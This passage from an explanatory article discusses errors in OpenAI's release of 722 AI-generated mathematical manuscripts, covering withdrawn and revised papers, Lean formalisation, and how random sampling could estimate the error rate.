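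People still have to read or formalise the results that have no Lean version. OpenAI warned that some could contain errors and promised to add more formal proofs. By 7 October, it had withdrawn three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, leaving 719. Techno-Science doesn't report how many of these 17 were formalised, so we can't use them to judge how much safer the formalised results are. The 17 make up 2.4% of the collection, but this is a poor estimate of the error rate because it counts only problems found within a day, not those found by checking a random sample.

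People could learn more with little effort by checking a random sample. If specialists read 30 randomly chosen unformalised manuscripts and found no serious error, the rule of three would put the error rate below about 10%. That would help people decide how far to trust the rest, but a mathematician who wanted to build on a particular theorem would still have to check its proof.

Mathematicians also want to understand a proof, as well as check it. OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians before the release. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) reports that the group did not endorse the proofs and wants funding for researchers to understand the results and connect them to existing mathematics. With Lean, people may not need to check a proof line by line, but they still need just as long to learn why the theorem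 is true.
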